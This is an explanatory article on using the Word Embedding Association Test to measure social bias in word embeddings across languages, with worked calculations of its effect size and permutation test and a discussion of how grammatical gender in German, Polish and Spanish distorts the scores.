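# The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in Languages Other Than English

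## What does WEAT measure, and why is another language a problem for it?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for associations between groups of words, such as men's names with careers and women's names with family. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer program assigns to words after processing a large body of text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) introduced the test. The researchers modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a reaction-time experiment from psychology, and built and checked it on English. Others have since applied it to dozens of languages, where the same calculation does not always measure the same thing.

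### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are based on an old idea in linguistics, which J. R. Firth summed up in 1957 as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours, so a record of a word's neighbours is a rough record of its meaning.

The simplest such record is a large table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. A program slides a window along the text, and whenever two words fall inside the window together, it adds one to the cell where their row and column meet. Singh's university lecture slides, *Natural Language Processing* (2024), give four words on either side as an example of a window. Each row of the finished table is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In an invented example with only two columns, "garden" and "sting", the word "tulip" occurs 8 times near "garden" and once near "sting",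 so its vector is (8, 1). The vector for "rose" is (16, 2), and the vector for "wasp" is (2, 9).

Real tables have very long rows, mostly zeros, and the usual embedding programs produce shorter ones. GloVe compresses counts of this kind into a few hundred numbers per word. Word2vec produces similar vectors by learning to predict which words occur near which. FastText works like word2vec but also learns vectors for fragments of a word's spelling, so words with the same ending share part of their vectors. Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) from Common Crawl, a large crawl of the web, with a ten-word window. It holds 2.2 million distinct tokens, each with a vector of 300 numbers. They report that the compression greatly amplifies the signal in the raw counts, which had given much weaker results in pilot work.

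No single one of those 300 numbers has a plain meaning. What matters is how the vectors lie relative to each other, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The inner product tends to be larger for longer vectors, and in a table of counts, common words have longer vectors because their counts are higher. Dividing by the two lengths removes this effect. In the invented example, "rose" is twice as frequent as "tulip" but appears with the same words in the same proportions, so the cosine between them is 1. Between "tulip" and "wasp" it is 25 / (√65 × √85), or about 0.34. A cosine of 0 means that the vectors are at right angles, and −1 means that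 they point in opposite directions.

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText all produce static embeddings, in which a word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues pointed out that such an embedding combines every sense of a word into a single vector, which is a problem for a first name like Will, and that it has no vectors for phrases of several words. Language models such as BERT instead compute contextual embeddings, with a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "Will" in "Will called" and "will" in "she will call" get different vectors. WEAT needs one vector per word. According to *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023), its design suits static embeddings, and a later variant for contextual embeddings first places the test words in template sentences.

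### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) explains the idea behind the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with a thought experiment. You see faces and names in alternation, and you say "hello" to anything male and "goodbye" to anything female, which is easy. The rule is then reversed for names only, so that you say "hello" to male faces and female names. Each rule is still easy by itself, but mixing them is hard, so you slow down or make mistakes. How much you slow down measures how strongly you associate male names with male faces.

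In the experiments, subjects sat at a computer and sorted words with two keys, one for each hand. The procedure has five steps. In the first experiment, subjects began by learning to press one key for flower names (rose, tulip) and the other for insect names (bee, wasp). They then used the same keys to sort pleasant words (happy, peace) from unpleasant ones (rotten, ugly). The third step combined the two tasks, with flowers and pleasant words on one key and insects and unpleasant words on the other. The fourth step swapped the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth combined the tasks again, so that insects shared a key with pleasant words. The measure is the difference in response time between the two combined steps. Half of the subjects did the two pairings in the opposite order, because order has some influence on the result.

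Thirty-two psychology students took this version. They were on average 167 milliseconds slower when insects shared a key with pleasant words than when flowers did. The effect size, which is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, was 1.35 after a logarithmic transformation of the times. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The effect size for musical instruments and weapons was 1.66. Greenwald and colleagues chose flowers and insects because hardly anyone would dispute that people like flowers better, and a new test should first be able to detect a preference that is already known.

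Greenwald and colleagues then tested attitudes on which people differ. They gave Korean American and Japanese American students a version with Korean and Japanese surnames, and each group was faster when its own group's names shared a key with pleasant words. IAT scores therefore depend on who takes the test, and can differ between people even when the words are the same. They also need not agree with what people report about themselves. In the flower and weapon tests, the correlation between IAT scores and questionnaire answers averaged only 0.19, though this may partly be because people vary little in how much they like flowers. Psychologists still argue about what the IAT measures and how reliably.

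### From reaction times to cosines

In WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues adapted the IAT to word embeddings, taking high cosine similarity rather than a fast response as the sign of a strong association. The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It computes how much closer each target word is, on average, to the words in A than to those in B, then compares the results for X and Y. It reports the difference using an effect size and a significance test, both adapted from ordinary statistics.

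Caliskan and colleagues noted that the analogy has limits. The "subjects" in WEAT are words, so its effect sizes and significance levels do not mean what they mean in an experiment on people, even when the numbers are similar. WEAT describes a body of text as one particular program has compressed it. But it needs no volunteers, and anyone with enough text can run it in seconds. Caliskan and colleagues suggested using it to study groups that psychologists cannot test, such as historical populations.

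The 2017 paper took the word lists for eight of its tests from published IATs that dealt with general social attitudes and used words rather than pictures. Two more tests use applicants' names from a hiring experiment. The embedding showed the expected association in all ten. The tests are numbered T1 to T10 below, in the paper's order, and in each row the first target set is expected to go with the first attribute set.

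| Test | Targets (X vs Y) | Attributes (A vs B) | Association it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Flowers (aster) vs insects (flea) | Pleasant (love) vs unpleasant (abuse) | People find flowers more pleasant than insects |
| T2 | Instruments (cello) vs weapons (sword) | Pleasant vs unpleasant | People find instruments more pleasant than weapons |
| T3 | European American (Adam) vs African American names (Jamel) | Pleasant vs unpleasant | Racial preference, with names from the 1998 IAT study |
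| T4 | European American (Brad) vs African American names (Hakim) | Pleasant vs unpleasant, as in T3 | Racial preference, with names from a hiring experiment |
| T5 | Same names as T4 | A shorter, later list: pleasant (joy) vs unpleasant (agony) | Same as T4 |
| T6 | Male (John) vs female names (Lisa) | Career (management) vs family (children) | Men with career, women with family |
| T7 | Mathematics (algebra) vs arts (poetry) | Male (brother) vs female words (sister) | Men with mathematics, women with arts |
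| T8 | Science (experiment) vs arts (dance) | Male vs female words | Men with science, women with arts |
| T9 | Mental (sad) vs physical illness (virus) | Temporary (occasional) vs permanent (always) | Mental illness as passing, physical illness as lasting |
| T10 | Young (Michelle) vs old people's names (Gertrude) | Pleasant vs unpleasant | Preference for the young |

Only some of these tests concern social prejudice. T1 and T2 validate the method, as they did in 1998, and a preference for flowers over insects is harmless. T3 to T5 concern race, T6 to T8 gender and T10 age, while T9 comes from a study of stigma about depression. Someone studying social bias may therefore leave some tests out, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a work on European languages, has a table of only the tests directly relevant to social bias. The word "bias" can also be confusing, because Caliskan and colleagues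 used it in the wide machine-learning sense of any prior information. They kept "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, so an embedding can have a strong bias about musical instruments, in their sense, without being harmful.

The names in T4 and T5 come from a hiring experiment rather than an IAT. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues used the names to test whether the embedding showed the same bias in how it associated them with pleasant and unpleasant words.

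The lists are short, with 6 to 32 words per set. Even in English, some of the African American names were too rare in the web text to have usable vectors. Caliskan and colleagues dropped them, along with an equal number of randomly chosen European American names to keep the sets the same size.

*Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) translated the tests into six other languages and kept the numbering, but listed old names before young ones in T10. Swapping the two target sets reverses the sign of the score, so readers comparing papers should check the order of the sets.

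### Grammatical gender and semantic gender

Researchers had good reason to want WEAT in other languages. Caliskan and colleagues noted that the cultural history stored in words can differ between languages, and a test that needs only text seems like an easy way to compare them. But three of the ten tests are about men and women, and many languages also classify words for many other things as masculine or feminine.

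Grammatical gender divides nouns into classes that are "reflected in the behavior of associated words", which may be articles, adjectives, pronouns or verbs. The definition is the linguist Charles Hockett's, from 1958, and is quoted in Kibort and Corbett's *Gender*. In Spanish, the article and adjective change with the noun, so a small boy is *el niño pequeño* and a small girl is *la niña pequeña*. Past-tense verbs also change in Russian, where a magazine *lezhal* ("lay") on the table but a book *lezhala*. According to Corbett's *Number of Genders*, a language has gender only if there is evidence for it outside the nouns themselves. Spanish has two genders, masculine and feminine, and German adds a neuter. Dutch also has two, common and neuter, which do not correspond to male and female.

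For nouns that denote people, grammatical gender usually follows sex, as in German *der Student* and *die Studentin* for a male and a female student. For lifeless things, it mostly has no apparent basis. The sun is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and the moon feminine (*la luna*), while in German the sun is feminine (*die Sonne*) and the moon masculine (*der Mond*). *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetçi, 2020) uses this pair to show how arbitrary the assignment is.

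Semantic gender comes from a word's meaning or from a stereotype attached to it. "Mother" is female by definition, while the English word "nurse" is female only by association, since it applies equally to men. Spanish *mujer* (woman) is feminine in both grammar and meaning, but *mesa* (table) is feminine only in grammar, and its English equivalent has no gender. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "gendered language" for one that has gender distinctions for all nouns, such as Spanish or German. English is not a gendered language in this sense because it marks gender only on pronouns such as "he" and "she" and on a fairly small number of nouns, such as "husband" and "wife" or "actor" and "actress".

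In Spanish, a good female nurse is *la buena enfermera* and a good male nurse is *el buen enfermero*, so the two nouns appear with different words even when both nurses are described in the same way. An embedding learns from those surrounding words. Firth's slogan therefore raises the question of whether the words around a noun also reveal its grammatical gender, which is the subject of *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019).

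Using WEAT in another language raises two problems. First, where nouns have grammatical gender, the articles and adjectives that agree with a noun are among the neighbouring words the program learns from, so a score for "male" and "female" may also reflect whether nouns are masculine or feminine. Second, the word lists were written for Americans, with names such as Brad and Jamel and science words such as NASA. In another language, these words may be rare or have quite different associations.

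## How is the WEAT effect size calculated, and how should it be read?

WEAT uses four word lists and their vectors to calculate an effect size, d, and a p-value. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and working through it shows where grammatical gender and translated word lists distort the result.

### The association score

The calculation begins with one target word at a time. Caliskan and colleagues define the association score of a word w as

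s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over all a in A − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over all b in B

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives an invented example in which "he" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two words in B. Its score is the difference between the two averages, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. A positive score means that the word is closer to A on average, and a negative score means that it is closer to B. Caliskan and colleagues average over lists because most words have several meanings, which makes comparing two single words noisy.

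The score has no fixed scale. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, show this by rewriting the formula. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, and let **â** be the average of the A vectors and **b̂** the average of the B vectors. Then

s(w, A, B) = cos(**w**, **â** − **b̂**) × |**â** − **b̂**|

A cosine is never more than 1, so no word can score higher than the distance between the two averages. If male and female words lie close together in an embedding, every target word has a small score, however strong the stereotype. Schröder and colleagues measured this distance in ten language models with 25 pairs of gendered words, and most of their figures fall between 0.2 and 1.1. They also list 5.2 for XLNet, but two averages of unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so at least that figure probably comes from unscaled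 vectors. Even without these measurements, the algebra rules out comparing raw scores between two embeddings, and so between two languages.

### The effect size

Caliskan and colleagues combine the scores in two ways. The test statistic, which they need for the significance test, is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

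The effect size takes means in place of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words, X and Y together:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

Suppose each target set has two words. The X words score 0.10 and 0.06, and the Y words score −0.02 and −0.06. The sums are 0.16 and −0.08, so S is 0.24. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, which differ by 0.12.

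The mean of all four scores is 0.02. The scores differ from it by 0.08, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.08, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.016. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.063, so d = 0.12 / 0.063 = 1.90. Dividing by 3 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.073, which lowers d to 1.64.

The original formula uses "std-dev" without specifying whether this is the population or sample standard deviation. Schröder and colleagues use the population version in their proofs, while *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version. The choice changes d a lot with four words, but only by about 3 per cent with eight words in each target set and about 1 per cent with 25, so at those sizes it cannot explain a large disagreement between two published results.

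### The permutation test

The p-value answers a narrow question. Suppose there is no difference between X and Y in how close they are to A and B. The division of the target words into X and Y is then arbitrary, and other divisions of the same words into two equal halves should often give a test statistic just as large. The permutation test goes through the divisions and counts:

p = share of all equal divisions (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

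The test is one-sided because it counts only divisions that favour the expected direction. The article's text describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula permutes the target words, and later papers follow the formula.

The six ways to divide the example's four words into two pairs give S values of 0.24, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.24. None is greater than the observed 0.24, so the formula as printed gives p = 0, which is absurd for four words. Counting the observed division, as is more usual, gives 1/6, or 0.17, the lowest p possible with four words. With six words in each set, as in the lists for mental and physical illness (T9), there are 924 divisions. With eight there are 12,870, so p can go as low as 0.00008. Lists of 25 words have more than 10¹⁴ divisions, so a program has to draw a random sample of them.

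The standard deviation is the same for every division of the target words into two equal sets, because the words are the same, so ranking the divisions by S also ranks them by d. The p-value depends almost entirely on d and the number of target words. Across all equal divisions of N target words, d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2/√(N − 1), which is 0.52 for two sets of eight and 0.29 for two sets of 25. For p to fall below 0.05, d has to reach roughly 0.85 with sets of eight but only about 0.47 with sets of 25.

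In English, Caliskan and colleagues found d = 1.50 both for flowers and insects (T1) and for the names from the hiring experiment (T4). The p-value was 10⁻⁷ for T1, which has 25 words in each set, and 10⁻⁴ for T4, which has 16. If a list in another language loses words because the embedding has no vector for them, the p-value will be higher even if d stays the same.

Losing words can also leave X and Y with different lengths, so their sums are no longer directly comparable. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of WEAT across languages, modifies the test statistic to allow for this. A negative d means that the association runs in the opposite direction, and the paper treats this reversed association as statistically significant if the one-sided p-value is above 0.95. A reader who looks only for p-values below 0.05 would miss it.

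The permutation test reshuffles only the target words. The attribute words, the text and the embedding stay the same, so a small p-value is not evidence that another list of pleasant words, or another embedding of the same language, would give the same result.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also object that the test treats averages as if they were data. Each association score is a mean of many cosines, which vary widely. The two simulated a WEAT with eight words in every set and no bias, drawing each cosine from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. One sample had S = 0.39 and d = 1.27, with a low p-value. When they compared that sample's raw cosines directly, the difference between the X and Y words in closeness to A had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.061, and the difference in closeness to B was not significant.

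They picked that sample because it was unusual, so it does not prove that the permutation test gives false positives more often than it should. Any valid test gives p below 0.05 in one unbiased sample out of twenty. But the example does show that a d of 1.27 can come from a small difference. The mean association scores of the two sets differed by about 0.05, while individual cosines routinely vary by 0.08.

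### What a given d means

When X and Y have the same number of words, the variance of all the scores splits neatly into two parts:

variance of all scores = average variance within the two sets + (difference between the means / 2)²

In the example this is 0.0004 + 0.0036 = 0.0040. The variance within the sets cannot be negative, so the standard deviation is at least half the difference between the means, and d cannot exceed 2. Schröder and colleagues prove the same limit in a different way and show that d reaches 2 or −2 only when all the X words have one score and all the Y words have another. The limit is higher for sets of unequal length, for example 2.12 for ten words against five. For equal sets, using the sample standard deviation lowers it slightly, to 1.94 for two sets of eight.

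Half of d is the correlation between a word's set and its score, and squaring that correlation gives the share of the variance in scores that lies between the sets. In the example, d = 1.90 means that 90 per cent of the variance in the four scores comes from the difference between X and Y. At d = 1.24 the share is 38 per cent, and at d = 0.8 it is 16 per cent.

Many papers describe WEAT effect sizes with the labels used for Cohen's d, a standard effect size in psychology, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, do the same and call the two measures analogous. The two are nearly equal for small effects. But the usual Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups, so it has no upper limit. Calculated that way, the effect size in the example is 6 instead of 1.90. A WEAT result of 1.5 corresponds to about 2.3,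 and one of 1.8 to about 4.1. A modest difference between two high WEAT scores can therefore mean a big difference in how far apart the sets are.

Because d is a ratio, it does not depend on the size of the cosines. If all four scores in the example are multiplied by 0.1, the difference between the means becomes 0.012, the standard deviation becomes 0.0063, and d is still 1.90. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's invented scores of 0.5 and 0.3 for "he" and "man", and −0.6 and −0.3 for "woman" and "she", are several times larger but also give a d of about 1.9. A large d can therefore come from tiny differences between cosines. When each target set has only one word, there is no variance within the sets, and d is 2 or −2 however small the difference. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) cites this case in arguing that WEAT overestimates bias.

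Adding the same amount to every score does not change d either. If the four scores were 0.30, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.14, every word would be closer to A than to B, and d would still be 1.90. The young and old people's names in T10 gave d = 1.21, which means only that young names lean further towards the pleasant words than old names do. This is easily misread as showing that the embedding links old names with unpleasant words, but both sets might lean towards pleasant, or both towards unpleasant. The scores themselves are needed to tell which.

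An effect size of zero does not prove that an embedding is free of bias. If the X words score 0.10 and −0.10, and the Y words score the same, d is 0 even though every word leans one way or the other. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm an association but cannot rule one out. They also point out that d is undefined when all the target words have exactly the same score, because the standard deviation is then zero. This would happen if the target words were scientific and artistic occupations that all leaned towards men to the same degree.

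A higher d also doesn't always mean that the two sets are easier to tell apart. Suppose that the X words score 0.20 and 0.02, and the Y words −0.02 and −0.20. Every X word is above every Y word, and d is 1.55. Now take ten words in each set. Nine X words score 0.05 and one scores −0.05, while nine Y words score −0.05 and one scores 0.05. One word in each set is now on the wrong side, but d is 1.60, because the other scores are so uniform. Schröder and colleagues found the same thing when they used vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to score job titles that people stereotype as male or female. The male and female jobs separated clearly in a small selection of titles and overlapped a little in a larger one, but the larger selection had the higher d. Big differences in d were still informative in their tests. In an early GPT model, where male and female jobs had similar scores,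 d was low. They recommend using WEAT to establish whether a bias exists, and advise against using it to measure how large the bias is.

### The version for single words

Some questions concern one set of target words with no opposing set. For these, Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It scores each word separately:

score of w = (mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over A − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over B) / standard deviation of cos(**w**, **x**) over all x in A and B

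The numerator is again the association score, but the denominator is the standard deviation of the word's cosines across the attribute words, whereas d uses the standard deviation of scores across target words. For "he" in the example above, the four cosines 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.255, so the score is 0.50 / 0.255 = 1.96. Like d, it lies between −2 and 2 when A and B have the same number of words. Later papers, including work by Ono and colleagues, call the single-word version single-category WEAT (SC-WEAT).

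Caliskan and colleagues used it to check whether an embedding reflects facts about the world. They took occupations from 2015 data of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the percentage of workers in each who were women. The embedding has no vectors for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out phrases they could not shorten. For the 50 occupations that remained, they computed how strongly each word leaned towards female words and used a linear regression to relate that to the percentage of women. The correlation was 0.90. They repeated the exercise with 50 first names that both men and women have, using the 1990 US census, and got 0.84. They thought the age of the census data might explain the weaker result.

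These correlations are easier to interpret than an effect size d because they relate the scores to something outside the embedding. They also make it less clear what counts as "bias". The vector for "nurse" is closer to words for women than to words for men partly because most American nurses are women, and the score does not distinguish that fact from a stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "veridical", meaning that they reflect how things are.

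### The English results beside the human ones

The table lists the effect sizes from the IAT studies that Caliskan and colleagues set out to replicate, next to their own results with GloVe and with word2vec. T4 and T5 have no IAT counterpart.

| Test | IAT, people | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Flowers vs insects | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| T2 Instruments vs weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
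| T3 European vs African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| T4 Names from the hiring experiment | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| T5 Same names, shorter attribute lists | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| T6 Male vs female names, career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| T7 Mathematics vs arts, male and female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| T8 Science vs arts, male and female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| T9 Mental vs physical illness | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
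| T10 Young vs old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The effect sizes in each row do not show that the embedding is more sexist than people about careers (1.81 in WEAT against 0.72 in the IAT) or less sexist about science (1.24 against 1.47). In an IAT, the standard deviation describes how much people differ from each other, so d is large when nearly everyone reacts the same way. In WEAT, it describes how much words differ from each other, so d is large when the eight male names have similar associations to each other, as do the eight female names. Caliskan and colleagues rule out a direct numerical comparison for this reason, since the vectors do not show how the people who wrote the text differ.

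The WEAT and IAT versions of a test do not always match in content either. Caliskan and colleagues explained in their 2016 preprint that for T8, people in the original study sorted a mixture of mathematics and science words against arts and language words, while the WEAT version used only science and arts. The number of people tested for each IAT result also ranges from 26 for T3 to about 43,000 for T10, which ran on a website.

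Across the eight tests that have both, the GloVe and IAT effect sizes are barely correlated (about −0.14), and the test with the smallest human effect, T6, has the largest WEAT effect. Eight pairs are too few to say much about the true relationship, but the article does show that the two effects have the same direction in all eight tests.

The word2vec column is the most useful for comparing languages. Caliskan and colleagues used vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News, far less text than the Common Crawl behind the GloVe vectors. The word lists were almost the same, apart from names missing from one embedding or the other. Most of the gender results barely changed, and the gender associations of the occupation words correlated at 0.88 between the two embeddings. The results for names were much less stable. The T3 effect size fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the T10 effect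 vanished (p = 0.57).

The preprint reported significant effects in all of the word2vec tests. The supplement to the final article attributes the exception to the short list and to names that were rare in the news text. It still describes the other effects as large, although 0.58 and 0.72 are medium by Cohen's convention. Within English, then, changing the embedding moved one effect size by 0.83 and another by 1.29. A gap of that size between two languages could come from the text and the program that produced the vectors, even if speakers of the two languages held the same attitudes.

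## How does grammatical gender change a WEAT score?

In a gendered language, grammar is a source of error in addition to the choice of embedding. It can shrink or inflate the WEAT score for a gender stereotype, or reverse its sign, even when speakers' attitudes stay the same.

### How agreement gets into the vectors

In German, a young woman is *eine junge Frau* and a young man is *ein junger Mann*. *Wissenschaft* ("science") is feminine and *Beruf* ("occupation") is masculine, so a new science is *eine neue Wissenschaft* and a new occupation is *ein neuer Beruf*. In phrases like these, the words for "woman" and "science" share the article *eine* and adjectives ending in *-e*, while the words for "man" and "occupation" share *ein* and adjectives ending in *-er*. Pronouns also agree with the noun's gender, so German speakers refer to physics (*die Physik*) as *sie*, which also means "she".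 In Polish, past-tense verbs agree as well, so the words for "physics" and "woman" both take *była* ("was"), while the word for "man" takes *był*.

The German noun *Physik* (physics) is feminine, so it takes the same articles and pronouns as *Frau* (woman), *Mutter* (mother) and *Tochter* (daughter). Articles and pronouns are among the most common words in any text, so the vector for *Physik* ends up somewhat closer to theirs than its meaning alone would place it. With male words as A and female words as B, grammatical agreement therefore lowers the association score of a feminine noun and raises that of a masculine one, regardless of people's attitudes toward what the noun names.

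Grammatical gender affects even which words are nearest neighbours in an embedding. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) point out in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* that most of the ten nearest neighbours of Italian *gita* (trip, feminine) are feminine, and that *viaggio* (journey, masculine) is not among them, although "journey" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "trip" in English.

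FastText can also pick up a noun's gender from its spelling, because it uses fragments of words and many nouns have an ending that indicates their gender. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) uses Polish word lists in which all eight words for women end in *-a*, including *kobieta* (woman) and *matka* (mother), and so do all eighteen science words, such as *fizyka* and *algebra*. How much these shared endings affect the vectors depends on the length of the fragments, since two words that share only their last letter may have no fragment in common.

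Word embeddings carry a strong grammatical gender signal. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained a simple classifier to sort inanimate nouns into masculine and feminine by their fastText vectors in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and it was right more than 96 per cent of the time. They also scored individual words. The Spanish word for strength, *fuerza*, is grammatically feminine, and it leaned towards the female words with an effect size of 1.0, even though strength is stereotypically a male trait.

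### The effect on d: an illustration

Invented numbers make the effect on d easier to follow. Suppose that a word's association score has two parts, a stereotype and a shift that depends only on grammatical gender:

s(w) = stereotype + 0.04 for a masculine noun

s(w) = stereotype − 0.04 for a feminine noun

Suppose eight science words each have a stereotype of +0.02, which places them closer to the male words, and eight arts words each have a stereotype of −0.02. A shift of 0.04 is plausible. Gonen and colleagues measured +0.073 for Italian *secolo* (century, masculine) and −0.079 for *zuppa* (soup, feminine) on a similar scale.

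Without grammatical gender, every science word scores 0.02 and every arts word scores −0.02. The means differ by 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the effect size d is 2.0, the highest possible value.

When half of each list is feminine, four science words score 0.06 and four score −0.02, while four arts words score 0.02 and four score −0.06. The shifts cancel within each list, so the means are still 0.02 and −0.02. But the standard deviation rises to 0.045, and d falls to 0.89. This is less than half its previous value, although the stereotype is as strong as before. With only eight words in each list, 0.89 is on the border of statistical significance. Balancing the lists therefore keeps gender from changing the difference in means, but not from increasing the standard deviation.

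Real word lists are rarely balanced for gender. If six of the eight science words are feminine but only three of the eight arts words are, the mean for science drops to 0 and the mean for arts rises to −0.01. The difference shrinks to 0.01, and d is 0.27. The table includes this case and a few others.

| Feminine science words (of 8) | Feminine arts words (of 8) | Difference between means | Standard deviation | d |
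|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grammatical gender | No grammatical gender | 0.04 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.051 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.01 | 0.028 | −0.36 |

In this model the difference between the means is 0.04 − 0.08 × (feminine share of the science words − feminine share of the arts words). The sign reverses once the feminine share is more than 50 percentage points higher among the science words than among the arts words. More generally, this threshold is the size of the stereotype divided by the size of the grammatical shift, so when the stereotype is weaker, a smaller imbalance reverses the result.

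If every word in both lists is feminine, the shift lowers all the scores equally, so d does not change. Grammatical gender can also make a stereotype appear when the model contains none. With the stereotype removed from the model, but still with three feminine words in the science list and six in the arts list, d is 0.76.

### Science words in German and Polish

Grammatical gender can reverse a WEAT result only if it differs between the word lists being compared. In the test that expects science to be associated with men, the German words *die Wissenschaft* (science), *die Physik* and *die Chemie* are all feminine, but so are *die Kunst* (art), *die Musik* and *die Geschichte* (history). Grammatical gender may therefore have fairly little effect on this test in German, but it has a larger effect in Polish.

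Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, ran WEAT on fastText vectors in seven languages. For Polish, they took the science and arts words from Project Implicit's Polish pages. The result had the wrong sign, with science closer to the female words. They found that most of the Polish science words were feminine nouns. When they removed the direction in the vector space that corresponds to grammatical gender, the result moved towards the association that people show in the IAT. They reported no effect size for either result and left the matter to later work.

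The same paper reports that the variance in effect size across the seven languages was 0.13 for flowers and insects, 0.09 for instruments and weapons, and 0.45 for gender and science. Toney-Wails and Caliskan interpret the high variance for gender and science as a sign that the gender association is specific to culture and language. The Polish case suggests that some of that variance is due more to noun endings than to culture.

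Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan supplied the missing numbers, using longer lists of 18 science words and 18 humanities words in each language. The table shows their effect sizes and the number of feminine words in each list, based on the gender given in dictionaries.

| Language | Feminine science words (of 18) | Feminine humanities words (of 18) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.88 |
| German | 16 | 16 | 0.50 |
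| French | 17 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 17 | 14 | −0.01 |
| Polish | 18 | 12 | −0.26 |
| Spanish | 18 | 13 | −0.32 |

The scores are roughly what the model predicts. German, whose two lists have equal numbers of feminine words, has the highest score of the five gendered languages, and the two languages with the largest imbalance have negative scores. The masculine words in the humanities lists include journalism, drawing and dancing (Spanish *periodismo*, *dibujo* and *baile*), and the Spanish list contains *periodismo* twice. But in IATs, people in all of these countries associate science with men, and the Polish IAT score is the highest of the six.

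Gender counts cannot fully explain the scores, because French and Italian have the same counts but their scores differ by 0.31. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan add that some words pick up a stronger grammatical signal than others, for example because they are more frequent in the text. The model also does not reproduce the Polish result with the numbers used in the illustration. If neuter nouns have no shift, the Polish lists would only lower the difference between the means from 0.04 to 0.02. Reversing the difference would require a grammatical shift more than four times as large as the stereotype, and the shift in the illustration is only twice as large.

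The negative scores are also weak. With 18 words in each list, d has to reach about 0.56 in either direction for p to fall below 0.05, and only English, of the six languages, reaches that. The Polish and Spanish results are better described as showing no stereotype than as firmly associating women with science.

### The subtitle experiment

McCurdy and Serbetçi compared the size of the grammatical gender effect with that of a stereotype. They used subtitles from the same films and programmes in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, with 5,700 documents and between 2.6 and 2.9 million words per language. English and Dutch, which don't have separate masculine and feminine noun classes, served as the comparison. Because word2vec starts from random numbers and gives slightly different vectors each time, they trained ten embeddings for each language and averaged the results.

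They then made a second version of every corpus by lemmatising it, or replacing each word with its dictionary form. In Spanish, for example, *la llave bonita* (the pretty key) becomes *el llave bonito*, so the article and the adjective no longer show that the noun is feminine. For Dutch and English, they also changed all gendered pronouns to "he". They trained ten more embeddings on each lemmatised corpus.

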